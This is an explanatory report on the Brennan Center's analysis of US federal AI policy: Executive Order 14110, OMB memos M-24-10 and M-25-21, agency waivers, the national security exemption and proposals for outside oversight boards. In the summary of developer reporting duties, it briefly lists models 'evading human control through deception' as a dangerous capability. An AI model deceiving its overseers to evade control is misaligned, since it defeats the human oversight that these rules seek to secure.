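# The Brennan Center for Justice on federal AI policy and executive orders

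## The Brennan Center and the federal documents it has judged

The Brennan Center for Justice is a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law, named after William J. Brennan Jr., a former US Supreme Court justice. Most of its work concerns voting, criminal justice and the limits on government power. Since the fall of 2023, its lawyers have also written about federal policy on artificial intelligence, including the rules that agencies must follow when they use AI, the exemption of intelligence and military systems from those rules, and federal attempts to block state AI laws.

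The Brennan Center describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, and as a think tank, an advocacy group and a "communications hub." It litigates and works with elected officials on legislation. Its papers on AI are therefore arguments for a position as well as accounts of the law, and their predictions about how agencies and courts will behave need checking against what happened.

Much of the Center's writing on agencies and AI comes from its Liberty and National Security Program. Faiza Patel, the program's senior director, specializes in government surveillance and has testified before the homeland security committees of both houses of Congress in favor of limiting it, according to the Brennan Center's profile of her. Amos Toh, senior counsel and manager in the program, was previously senior researcher on AI and human rights at Human Rights Watch, where he investigated the use of AI to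 degrade public services and exploit workers, according to the Center's profile of him. Two more of the program's lawyers, Ivey Dyson and Emile Ayoub, work on surveillance and technology, according to their pages on Just Security, an online journal of national security law where Patel sits on the board of editors. The group's surveillance background shows in the comments on draft AI rules that the Brennan Center (2023) sent the White House that December, which focused on face recognition at the FBI and social media monitoring at the Department of Homeland Security.

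Other Center staff approach AI through elections. A Brennan Center report on AI and democracy examines how the technology could affect voting and the way government represents citizens. The Center also raises elections when it defends state AI laws. *Congress Shouldn't Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025) relies on the example of the 25 states that had passed laws on AI in campaigns and elections. Ramachandran wrote *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025), the Center's main legal analysis of the president's move against such laws.

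### Statutes, executive orders and OMB memos

Almost all the federal AI rules that the Center has assessed come from the president or the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding guidance to federal agencies, rather than from Congress. The source determines how long a rule lasts and who has to obey it.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
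|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress passes it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | Anyone within its terms, including agencies, companies and states | Congress repeals or amends it, or a court strikes it down |
| Executive order | The president | The executive branch | The same president or a successor revokes it, or a court blocks it |
| OMB memo | OMB | The agencies that the memo covers | OMB rescinds or replaces it |

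An executive order cannot override a statute, and it reaches private companies only where Congress has already given the president some power over them. It also gives the government no new grounds to sue. Ramachandran pointed out in December 2025 that the Justice Department cannot sue a state for violating an executive order; it needs a federal statute or a provision of the Constitution. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) described Congress as the only branch able to establish and fund an independent authority for testing advanced models.

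When President Biden issued an executive order on AI, Paul Barrett of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warned in Just Security's *Experts React* (2023) that a successor could reverse the president's instructions, and that they lacked the "enforcement teeth" of good legislation. Biden's successor reversed them just over fourteen months later.

OMB memos get less attention, but they often matter most to agency staff because they turn a president's general wishes into tasks with deadlines. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, treat them as "intermediate instruments" whose importance often goes unrecognized. Friedler is not a detached observer, since she served in the Biden White House and contributed to its AI memo. A memo is easy to replace, but it can remain in effect after the order that led to it is revoked, because revoking the order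 does not by itself withdraw the memo.

Some agency duties are harder to undo because they are set by statute. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to compile use case inventories, which are published lists of the ways they use AI. A president can change the instructions for compiling the inventories but cannot abolish the requirement. The same statute exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from publishing inventories, so Congress would have to close that gap too.

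### The documents in order

- October 30, 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. OMB published a draft of the agency rules within days.
- March 28, 2024: OMB issued the final rules as memo M-24-10. They set minimum practices, meaning safeguards such as impact assessment and testing, for agency AI that affects people's rights or safety.
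- October 2024: Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day in office.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signed Order 14179, which told officials to review everything done under the revoked order.
- April 7, 2025: OMB released M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 and, as ML Strategies (2025) summarized it, put a single "high-impact" category in place of the earlier risk classes.
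- December 11, 2025: Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025) objected that the national framework meant to replace them did not yet exist.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signed an order on testing advanced models. According to MeriTalk, it asks companies to submit such models to the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The title, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security," appears in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), which welcomed the absence of mandatory licensing.
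- June 5, 2026: Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum with his own, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

### What Order 14110 required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and assigns work to much of the cabinet. The most relevant parts here are section 10.1, on the government's own use of AI, and section 4.2, on the companies that build the largest models.

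In section 10.1 Biden gave OMB 150 days to write guidance for agencies. (OMB issued M-24-10 on the 150th day.) Within 60 days of the guidance, each agency had to name a Chief AI Officer, who would both promote AI in the agency and manage its risks. The larger agencies also had to set up internal boards to govern AI. OMB was to list the uses of AI that agencies must presume to affect rights or safety, and to set minimum practices for all such uses. Biden named several of these practices:

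- consulting the public and assessing the quality of the data
- assessing and reducing discriminatory effects
- giving notice that AI is in use
- monitoring the system after deployment
- offering human consideration and a remedy to people who receive an adverse decision

Biden required safeguards but left OMB to decide how firm they would be. OMB had to specify all this "to the extent appropriate," and the named practices applied "where appropriate." Biden also wanted agencies to use the technology. The same section discourages them from broadly banning generative AI, which produces text and images, and recommends access with safeguards instead.

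None of this covered national security systems, which are government information systems that the law treats separately because they serve intelligence, military or classified work. Section 10.1(i) excludes AI used as a component of such a system and leaves it to a separate memorandum, which Biden issued a year later.

For developers, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. He directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, within 90 days and then on an ongoing basis, from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model." The term covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers a model learns in training) that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks. Biden's examples were helping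 non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, who held its parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behavior.

Since nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before training ends, Biden's order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department defined a better measure, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their existence, location and capacity. The order required companies to inform the government, but not to get permission before releasing a model.

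Patel responded within a week, in the collection that Just Security first published on November 6, 2023. She welcomed the order's principles and described the risk practices in OMB's draft as "fairly robust," but objected to the exemptions for national security and intelligence, which she called "huge loopholes." She accepted that such work might need adjusted procedures, but argued that Biden could at least have applied the order's principles to it. She did not discuss developers' reporting duties. On December 5, the Brennan Center commended OMB for the draft in a formal comment and repeated the objection to the exemptions. When the final memo appeared the following March, the Brennan Center (2024) again welcomed the safeguards and complained that agencies had too much freedom to avoid them.

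### What the revocation changed

Trump revoked Order 14110 as part of a long list of rescissions. The law firm alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) gives the revoking order's title as "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions." It is Order 14148 in the statutory notes reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, which list the revocation of Order 14110 under section 2(ggg).

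The repeal's immediate effect varied across parts of the order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* judged that the repeal had "little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially finished the tasks Biden set them. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, made a similar point to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying that the agencies had written their reports and anyone could build on them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, also expected finished products to survive, including a guide by the government's standards institute to the risks of generative AI, but thought other work was more vulnerable.

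That assessment fits the one-off tasks well but the standing duties less so. Developers were supposed to keep reporting for as long as they trained large models, and Trump withdrew the instruction behind that duty. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, so a later president could issue a similar instruction. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, described a broader reversal of the infrastructure for testing frontier (the most advanced) models. This goes a little far, since Trump did not abolish the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that worked with companies on such tests. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the January orders left its future open. Eric Gastfriend, the director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune (2025) that agencies had frozen AI policy work begun under Biden even before Order 14179 appeared.

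The agency safeguards stayed in place for eleven weeks after the order was revoked because they were in a separate document, M-24-10. In Order 14179, Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise the Biden memos, including M-24-10. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* quotes his instruction to advisers to identify any action under the old order that might "present obstacles to" the new policy, which was to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI.

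OMB's replacement kept much of the structure. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* listed the Chief AI Officers, governance boards and use case inventories among the parts retained. At least 57 agencies had named a Chief AI Officer by July 2024. The Federation of American Scientists also found similar elements in the two memos, but described the new model as more flexible and more controlled by each agency. Biden's national security memorandum lasted longer. Presidents are generally free to repeal such memoranda, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but Trump left this one in place until June 2026. NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* reported that he then faulted it for burdening the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates."

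In June 2025, the Brennan Center criticized a larger effort by the administration and its allies to "chip away at AI safety rules," which it said included a proposed ban on state AI regulation. It focused on the states and did not discuss the revocation of Order 14110.

Under both presidents, the executive branch has written the safeguards for its own use of AI, and it can rewrite them without Congress. This is why the Center's objections to M-24-10, which concern who may opt out of the safeguards and on what grounds, still apply even though the memo is no longer in force. The Center's work on intelligence and policing examines who checks the agencies when the public cannot see the systems they use. Because Congress has passed so little on AI, the states have passed their own laws, leading to a dispute over who may make AI law and whether a president can stop the states.

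## Waivers and opt-outs in the rules for federal agencies

The Brennan Center approved of most of M-24-10 but objected that an agency could work through the memo's questions properly and still apply few or none of the safeguards.

### How an agency applied the memo

In M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, then-OMB director Shalanda Young (2024) told agencies to review every current or planned use of AI. An agency first asked whether the system's output served as a "principal basis" for a decision or action. The memo's list of definitions does not include this phrase. It clearly covers a score that alone determines who receives a benefit, but it may not cover a score that a caseworker reads alongside ten other documents.

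The agency then asked what the decision affected. AI was rights-impacting if the decision concerned a specific person or entity and had a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if the decision could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

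OMB also listed purposes that it presumed to be rights-impacting or safety-impacting, including face matching by police, predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, and assessing risk in immigration cases. The lists covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, whereas the definitions covered only AI that served as a principal basis for one. A face-matching tool that strongly influenced arrests was therefore presumed to be covered by the rules, but the agency could remove it by finding that it was not a principal basis for those arrests.

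Under the minimum practices, an agency had to assess and test AI in either category before using it. The impact assessment had to cover the system's purpose, benefits, risks and data, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The agency had to test the system in conditions close to real ones, and an office that had not helped build it had to review the results. Afterwards, the agency had to monitor the system, review the risks at least once a year, train the operators and publish a plain-language description.

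For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, consult the affected communities, and notify people when AI led to a decision against them. Where practicable, it had to offer human review and let people choose a human instead of the AI.

An agency that had not done all this by December 1, 2024 had to stop using the system. It could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year, but the request had to include a plan for complying.

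### Two ways out

A waiver keeps the system inside the rules but lifts one or more of the minimum practices. The Chief AI Officer could grant one for a specific application after a written determination, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context. There were two permitted grounds:

- complying would "increase risks to safety or rights overall"
- complying would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"

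A finding that the AI is not a principal basis has a larger effect, because it exempts the system from all the minimum practices. For a use on OMB's lists, the Chief AI Officer had to make this finding personally and support it with a documented risk assessment. For a use on neither list, the agency only had to judge whether the definitions applied.

Officers could not delegate waivers or findings about listed uses. They had to report each one to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it was still valid, and publish a summary with the justification where law and government policy allowed. The memo gave OMB no procedure for approving or overturning these decisions and gave the public no way to appeal them.

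Waivers could not override existing law. OMB explained in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its published response to 208 public submissions, that the memo's practices supplement existing law. An officer could waive the memo's duty to notify people, but not notice required by the Constitution or a statute.

### The Center's argument

The Center's first premise is that the grounds for a waiver are "overbroad and vague," as it wrote in its comments on OMB's draft (Brennan Center for Justice, 2023). It asked for definitions and examples of when a waiver would be appropriate. In an April 2024 article in The Hill, the Center added that it was difficult to see how practices that mitigate risk could increase it. That overstates the point, because telling the public exactly how a fraud detector works could help people evade it. The complaint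 is stronger against the operations ground, because almost any safeguard slows an operation down, and the agency itself decides which operations are critical and how much delay is acceptable.

The second premise concerns the officer who decides. Chief AI Officers both promote and police AI, and the Center's 2023 comments predicted that operational pressure would outweigh oversight. In Just Security's *The Nuts and Bolts of Enforcing AI Guardrails*, Center staff pointed out that many of the first Chief AI Officers also held another operational job. A Chief Information Officer who wants the latest AI in the agency's systems is badly placed to question whether the agency needs it. Center staff recommended making the role a standalone post, as the Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services had already done.

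The same essay compared the $9.9 million that the Department of Homeland Security requested for its Chief AI Officer's office with the department's total request of $107 billion, a ratio of about one dollar in every 10,800. The ratio proves little, because the total also pays for border agents and disaster relief and would be far larger than any oversight office's budget. The essay also made a fairer comparison with the department's Privacy Office, which was to get $18 million and which the Center already considered too weak.

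Third, nobody outside the agency can reverse the decision. On the day OMB released the memo, the Brennan Center objected that waivers and opt-outs were "not subject to external review," and Patel called for OMB to review and challenge them rigorously. The memo's procedures include no such review. OMB has informal power over agencies because it helps them write their budget requests, and the Center's staff urged it to use that power to enforce the safeguards. In its response to comments, OMB declined to commit in advance to tying budget approvals to compliance.

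The Center therefore concluded that agencies could avoid the safeguards where people most need them. Toh told Federal News Network he expected agencies to seek waivers in the name of "critical law enforcement imperatives."

### The evidence behind it

Customs and Border Protection, part of Homeland Security, required asylum seekers at the Mexican border to use face recognition in the CBP One app to book appointments. The Brennan Center for Justice cited reports that the app failed to register many people with darker skin, including Haitians and Africans, which made it nearly impossible for them to apply. The Center used the case to argue for time limits on waivers, because managing the border is plainly a critical operation and an open-ended waiver could let a biased tool run for years.

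PATTERN is the algorithm that the Bureau of Prisons uses to estimate whether a federal prisoner will reoffend, as the First Step Act of 2018 requires. It mainly predicts re-arrest. The Center argued that arrest is a poor measure of crime and that using it produced unwarranted racial disparities. According to the Center's article in The Hill, the Justice Department found in 2021 that the algorithm overpredicted reoffending by Black, Asian and Hispanic people, which made them less likely to qualify for early release. The Center wanted a tool that predicts reconviction or a return to prison, but acknowledged that the necessary data is scattered across the databases of state courts and police forces.

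Both systems were in use before M-24-10, so they show why agencies need safeguards but not how agencies behave once they can waive them. As a third example, the Center described algorithms that more than two dozen states use to set home care hours under Medicaid, some of which left disabled people without care. Stricter waiver rules would not have applied to those algorithms, because OMB had already ruled that the memo did not cover state administration of federally funded programs.

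Direct evidence on opt-outs comes from New York City. A city law requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias and post the results, but only if the tools "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Each employer decides whether its tools meet that test. A Cornell University study of 391 employers found that fewer than 5 percent had posted audits, and Just Security reported that the researchers blamed the discretion the law gives employers. The test is close to the federal "principal basis" test, but the comparison is not exact because the study's count includes any employers that had no such tool, and because federal agencies had to report findings about listed uses to OMB.

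### The case for discretion

Federal agencies run hospitals, prisons, power systems and benefit programs, and a rule that suits one may obstruct another. OMB relied on this argument throughout its response to comments. It rejected a fixed list of covered uses because risk depends heavily on context, and it called a uniform notice requirement impractical. Some commenters had proposed limiting how long waivers last or not allowing them at all. OMB instead increased transparency through annual certification and published summaries, and did not explain why it had not adopted time limits.

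When Federal News Network suggested that agencies need some escape clause, Toh partly agreed. He said an agency in a hurry could do a shorter impact assessment first and a fuller one later, but should never skip the assessment, because an unassessed tool might damage the operation the agency wants to protect. He thought some disclosure duties could be waived, but only for genuinely sensitive information, and he doubted that agencies would classify information honestly.

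Toh's position is closer to OMB's than it sounds. Under OMB's rules, an officer had to assess the system's risks before waiving anything, including the impact assessment. That risk assessment had to address the harm of complying with a particular practice, but not the quality of the data or whether the agency needed AI for the task at all. Toh's rule would have kept those questions in the review but caused some delay.

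### What OMB accepted and what it refused

The table compares the Center's December 2023 requests with the two memos that followed. The requests predate M-25-21 by sixteen months, so the last column does not show the Center's opinion of that memo.

| Subject | The Center's request | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses missing from public inventories | A detailed reason to OMB for each, and yearly totals by agency | Agencies publish aggregate figures, including how many such uses affect rights or safety | Inventories continue; OMB sets the scope in separate instructions |
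| Information on riskier uses | Publish what agencies would otherwise tell only OMB | Inventories identify rights- and safety-impacting uses and their risks | Under the 2025 instructions, inventories identify high-impact uses and report safeguards for deployed ones |
| Data quality | Judge data by academic norms, not past practice | Document the data's origin, quality, representativeness and gaps | Summarize the data's quality and fitness for purpose |
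| Grounds for waivers | Define them and give examples | Same two grounds as the draft | Same two grounds |
| Length of waivers | A set period with annual review | No end date; the officer recertifies every year | No end date; the officer recertifies every year |
| Review of waivers | Review by OMB | Report to OMB within 30 days | Report to OMB within 30 days |
| Publication of waivers | Scope, duration and date of OMB's review | Summary and justification, where law and policy allow | Summary and justification, where law and policy allow |

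OMB's biggest change from the draft was to make more information about waivers public. Control over waivers hardly changed. The same officer still granted them on the same grounds, and a waiver lasted for as long as that officer kept certifying it.

OMB's later reporting instructions, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), partly match the Center's position on secrecy. They bar agencies from withholding an AI use to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. Even when it withholds a use entirely, it must include any waived requirements in its public totals.

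### Continuity or retreat

OMB's replacement memo under Trump, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), repeats the waiver clause almost word for word and still forbids officers to delegate the waiver decision. It also keeps the principal-basis test, now as part of the definition of high-impact AI. OMB loosened the related rules in two places.

The first opt-out lets an agency find that a listed use of AI is not covered, despite the presumption that it is. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could make that finding, and the agency had to tell OMB within 30 days. Now "an appropriate agency official" can make the finding and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB sees it on request. The agency must still publish a summary.

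OMB also exempted pilot programs from the minimum practices. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, but the memo sets no maximum number of months or people. The Chief AI Officer must certify the pilot. People should be able to opt in or out "when possible," and the agency applies the practices "where practicable."

Brookings concluded in May 2025 that the continuity between the Biden and Trump memos on AI was more striking than the change. It listed public disclosure of waivers as new, although the Biden memo, M-24-10, already required it. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, took the opposite view. In *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, Wildgen granted that the new memo was strong in some areas but objected that it omitted explicit language on civil rights enforcement and transparency.

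Brookings is right about waivers, but the text of M-25-21 supports Wildgen on civil rights. The memo's seven minimum practices omit the earlier duties to compare performance across demographic groups, notify people of adverse decisions, and offer them a human alternative. Agencies must still watch for violations of civil rights law and offer appeals "when appropriate," but people who don't know AI was involved have little reason to appeal.

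The change in the officers' role is also relevant to the Center's second premise. MeriTalk quoted a White House fact sheet that recast Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates," so the officials who grant waivers now have even more reason to favor adoption.

### What agencies did

Agencies have not so far rushed to grant themselves waivers, contrary to what the Center may have predicted. Under M-24-10, many asked for more time instead. OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, according to *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, an article by BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. The 2024 inventory listed 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses, so the extensions covered nearly three in five of these if they all went to that group. Extensions, unlike waivers, needed OMB's approval. This is awkward for the Center's proposed remedy, because it wanted OMB to act as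 a check on agencies, and OMB approved delays on a large scale. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 before the extensions ran out and gave agencies until April 3, 2026.

Around that deadline, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found almost no waivers. One of the few, at the Energy Department, let a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory skip independent review. The tool did not need the waiver, because the department classed it as not high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach. The National Law Review reported that the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances," the kind of restraint the Brennan Center wanted.

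Agencies made far more use of the definition of high-impact AI. The 2025 inventories list about 3,600 uses, of which 445 are high-impact. Agencies accepted that another 110 were presumed high-impact but then determined that they were not, as FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported. Some agencies changed their labels around the deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system, and the Energy Department reclassified two Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These decisions may well be correct, since office software seldom determines anyone's rights.

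The law enforcement cases are harder to dismiss. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had called rights- or safety-impacting, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, while eight other uses gained one. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement uses, and the downgraded group included machine learning that sorts threats at FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

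The principal-basis test was already in M-24-10's definitions, although Brookings presents it as a Trump-era change. The downgrades therefore show how agencies can use the wording that the Center criticized in 2024. Friedler, who worked on the Biden memo, told FedScoop that the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer. The Center's December 2023 recommendations focused on waivers and did not address the test.

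Outsiders can rarely check whether a downgrade was justified. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool only as "text," which is too vague to judge how much weight an agent gives it.

Brookings found that agencies' public inventories lacked some required information about safeguards for more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses. A blank field does not prove that an agency skipped a safeguard, and agencies had to post the inventories by January 28, about two months before the safeguards were due. By April the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had also retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, where the requirements do not apply.

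In *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges that a panel of experts had identified. The guidance fully addressed two and partly addressed eight, and it did not specify the types of privacy risk that agencies should consider. GAO made two recommendations, and OMB did not comment. The audit did not examine waivers, so it is not evidence for or against the Center's prediction, but it suggests that an agency could complete every minimum practice and still overlook a serious privacy risk.

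When FedScoop published its survey in April, the month of the deadline, Homeland Security and Justice, the departments behind CBP One and PATTERN, had not yet posted updated inventories. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings did not consider the shutdown an excuse, since the department had known the date for a year.

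## The national security exemption and the call for outside oversight

M-24-10 required agencies that waived a safeguard to record their reasons and report them to OMB, but the memo did not cover national security systems. The Center's lawyers have argued since 2023 that this exemption is too wide and that someone outside the intelligence agencies should check how those agencies use AI.

### How the exemption works

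Federal law defines a national security system by what the government uses it for. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists intelligence activities, cryptologic work related to national security, the command of military forces, and equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. Patel (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, also includes classified systems and explains how three documents together exempted all these systems from the ordinary rules.

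In the Advancing American AI Act, Congress exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from publishing AI inventories and let other agencies omit sensitive law enforcement, national security and "other protected information." Biden kept those exceptions in Order 14110 and added one for national security systems, which the Act does not mention. OMB included all of them in its draft rules of November 2023. The Brennan Center for Justice pointed out that OMB had gone further than Congress by also exempting the intelligence agencies from testing their AI and managing its risks.

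The draft gave Chief AI Officers no say over national security systems. It also let agencies keep a program off the public list even after officials had described it in testimony to Congress.

The Center's comment to OMB explained why the exemption reaches people in the United States. A system qualifies if its use "involves intelligence activities," which under a 1981 executive order include collecting, keeping, analyzing and sharing information. Some of the agencies that do this work are mainly domestic. By statute, only the FBI's "intelligence elements" are part of the intelligence community, but the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence treat the whole bureau as a member. Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) is also a member.

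Agencies have not applied the exemption as broadly as this reading suggests they could. The Justice Department's public inventories list some FBI tools, including the threat-sorting software that the department later downgraded, but outsiders still cannot tell what the department left out.

Patel and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union called the arrangement a "two-tiered approach" in Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*. Biden had promised separate rules for national security, which they expected to be weaker. They wanted every agency to start from the same baseline, with narrow, public exceptions where a specific security need justified them.

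### Patel's evidence to the Senate

At the AI Insight Forums, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues heard from outside experts. Patel submitted her statement to the national security forum on December 6, 2023, the day after the Center sent its comment to OMB. According to Just Security, most of the executives and former officials on the 21-person panel wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly.

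Her first example was social media monitoring at the Department of Homeland Security, which ran at least 12 such programs. In 2020, I&A compiled dossiers on racial justice protesters. It used a tool called Tangles, whose advertised abilities include inferring "sentiments" from posts, to map the online footprints of protesters and their friends and family. The department's general counsel found in 2021 that I&A staff had been under pressure to support the Trump administration's political messaging and did not understand the difference between protected speech and threats. A year later, the inspector general found that the office still lacked comprehensive policies for collecting such material.

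Patel also cited evidence that monitoring seldom works. A 2016 department brief on refugee vetting found no clear link between social media posts and security concerns, even for applicants flagged in other checks. Intelligence officials who checked visa applicants' accounts concluded that the checks added "no value." I&A nevertheless sends its analyses to tens of thousands of police officers, who may use them to choose targets or justify surveillance.

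Her second case was face recognition at the FBI, which had access to more than 640 million face photos by 2019. The GAO reported in 2016 that the bureau had tested how often its system found a person who was in the database, but only in one scenario. It had not tested how often the system picked out the wrong person. The FBI reasoned that the system produced leads rather than identifications, so it could not produce a false match. But a search could return up to 50 candidates, and an agent had to choose among them. The GAO found in 2021 that the bureau did not track which outside face recognition systems its employees used, and in 2023 that almost none of the agents using Clearview AI, a tool built on photos scraped from the internet, had been trained to use it.

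The FBI evidence fits Patel's argument better than the I&A evidence does, because OMB's minimum practices require testing under realistic conditions and training operators. The I&A findings mostly concern the people reading the posts and the rules they worked under, and testing the software would not teach an analyst to recognize protected speech. In both cases, Patel relied on the government's own watchdogs, which could already find the problems but could not make the agencies fix them.

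She made five recommendations to Congress:

- Apply the principles of Order 14110 and OMB's draft to intelligence agencies and national security systems.
- Give PCLOB, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a wider mandate and more money, or create a new body to oversee AI.
- Pass a comprehensive privacy law that also covers data the government acquires from third parties.
- Require more disclosure, using the reports that agencies already file on predictive data mining as a model.
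- Make Homeland Security, the FBI and similar agencies review how people can challenge decisions that involve AI, with the attorney general approving the new procedures.

### Biden's national security memorandum

The White House released the separate rules on October 24, 2024, as National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and a framework document that held most of the detail and was easier to amend. Patel gave her first reactions in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a collection of expert comments.

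Patel commended the administration for addressing national security uses of AI, which the European Union had left out of its AI Act. The framework covered face recognition and social media monitoring when agencies used them inside the country or on Americans. It also covered watchlists and decisions about asylum and refugees. She thought the safeguards it required for these "high-impact" uses broadly resembled OMB's, but acknowledged that she had not yet studied them in detail. She welcomed a duty to assess data quality as an addition, although M-24-10 already required agencies to document data quality.

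The framework also banned some uses outright, but Patel considered most of the bans very narrow. One prohibited agencies from using AI to target people "solely" because they had exercised a constitutional right such as free speech. The word "solely" makes the ban easy to avoid, because an agency can usually find another reason. Officials who want to monitor a protest organizer, for example, can cite the organizer's travel or a friend's arrest. Toomey made the same objection in the collection, and wrote that the FBI and Homeland Security had long got around similar limits this way.

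Patel's larger complaint was secrecy. The public would not know which programs fell under NSM-25 and which under OMB's memo, so outsiders could not judge whether an agency was following the right rules. Chief AI Officers could again grant waivers, which they had to report to the national security adviser, but agencies had to publish only the total number. Their civil liberties officials were supposed to describe each waiver in annual reports, but Patel noted that such reports had often been "sanitized."

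Those officials were also the main internal check. Patel argued that Homeland Security's civil rights and privacy offices had failed to stop religious profiling or intelligence reports on journalists because they had weak powers and little support from the department's leaders. She wanted agencies to assign some of their new AI specialists to oversight.

### The proposal for an outside board

Patel and Toomey had already proposed an alternative in *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, which Just Security published after OMB issued M-24-10. They based it on PCLOB, which Congress made an independent agency in 2007 to review counterterrorism programs. Its members can read classified files and question agency staff. The board's reports informed the public about the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' call records and about warrantless surveillance under Section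 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

They did not think PCLOB, as it stood, could oversee AI. Its counterterrorism mandate might not cover the surveillance of racial justice protesters or counterintelligence programs aimed at Chinese Americans. Of its members, only the chair worked full time. At the end of 2023 the board had 25 staff, one of them identified as a technologist. Since its creation it had published just eight reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-ups. Its budget that year was $12.3 million, compared with $214.9 million for the Homeland Security inspector general.

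Congress could expand PCLOB or create a new authority. Either way, Patel and Toomey wanted it to have:

- a mandate covering all AI in national security systems, and civil rights as well as privacy
- full-time members with six-year terms, some of them experts in machine learning
- access to training data, test results and the models themselves, including a way to subpoena contractors
- notice from each agency of every existing or proposed system
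- a duty to seek declassification of its reports

The authority would review a system from the first decision to use it. If the risks to people's rights outweighed the need for the system, the authority could recommend, but not order, that the agency stop using it.

The case for giving the agencies more discretion rests on speed and secrecy. In the collection on NSM-25, Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that China would not observe American guardrails. He wanted the government to keep reviewing the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses because nobody could yet foresee all of AI's advantages. He also pointed out that AI can help defend the values its critics fear it threatens. Pugh supported responsible use, and he was discussing the memorandum, not the proposed board. The argument for secrecy is that people who learn what a surveillance system looks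 for can avoid it.

A PCLOB-style board would partly address this. Members with clearances can examine a system without exposing it, and a body that only gives advice need not delay an urgent operation. But agencies can also ignore advice, as they ignored the watchdogs in Patel's examples. Secrecy can still limit what the board tells the public. Critics, including one of PCLOB's own members, faulted the board for not trying to declassify its report on XKeyscore, a National Security Agency surveillance tool.

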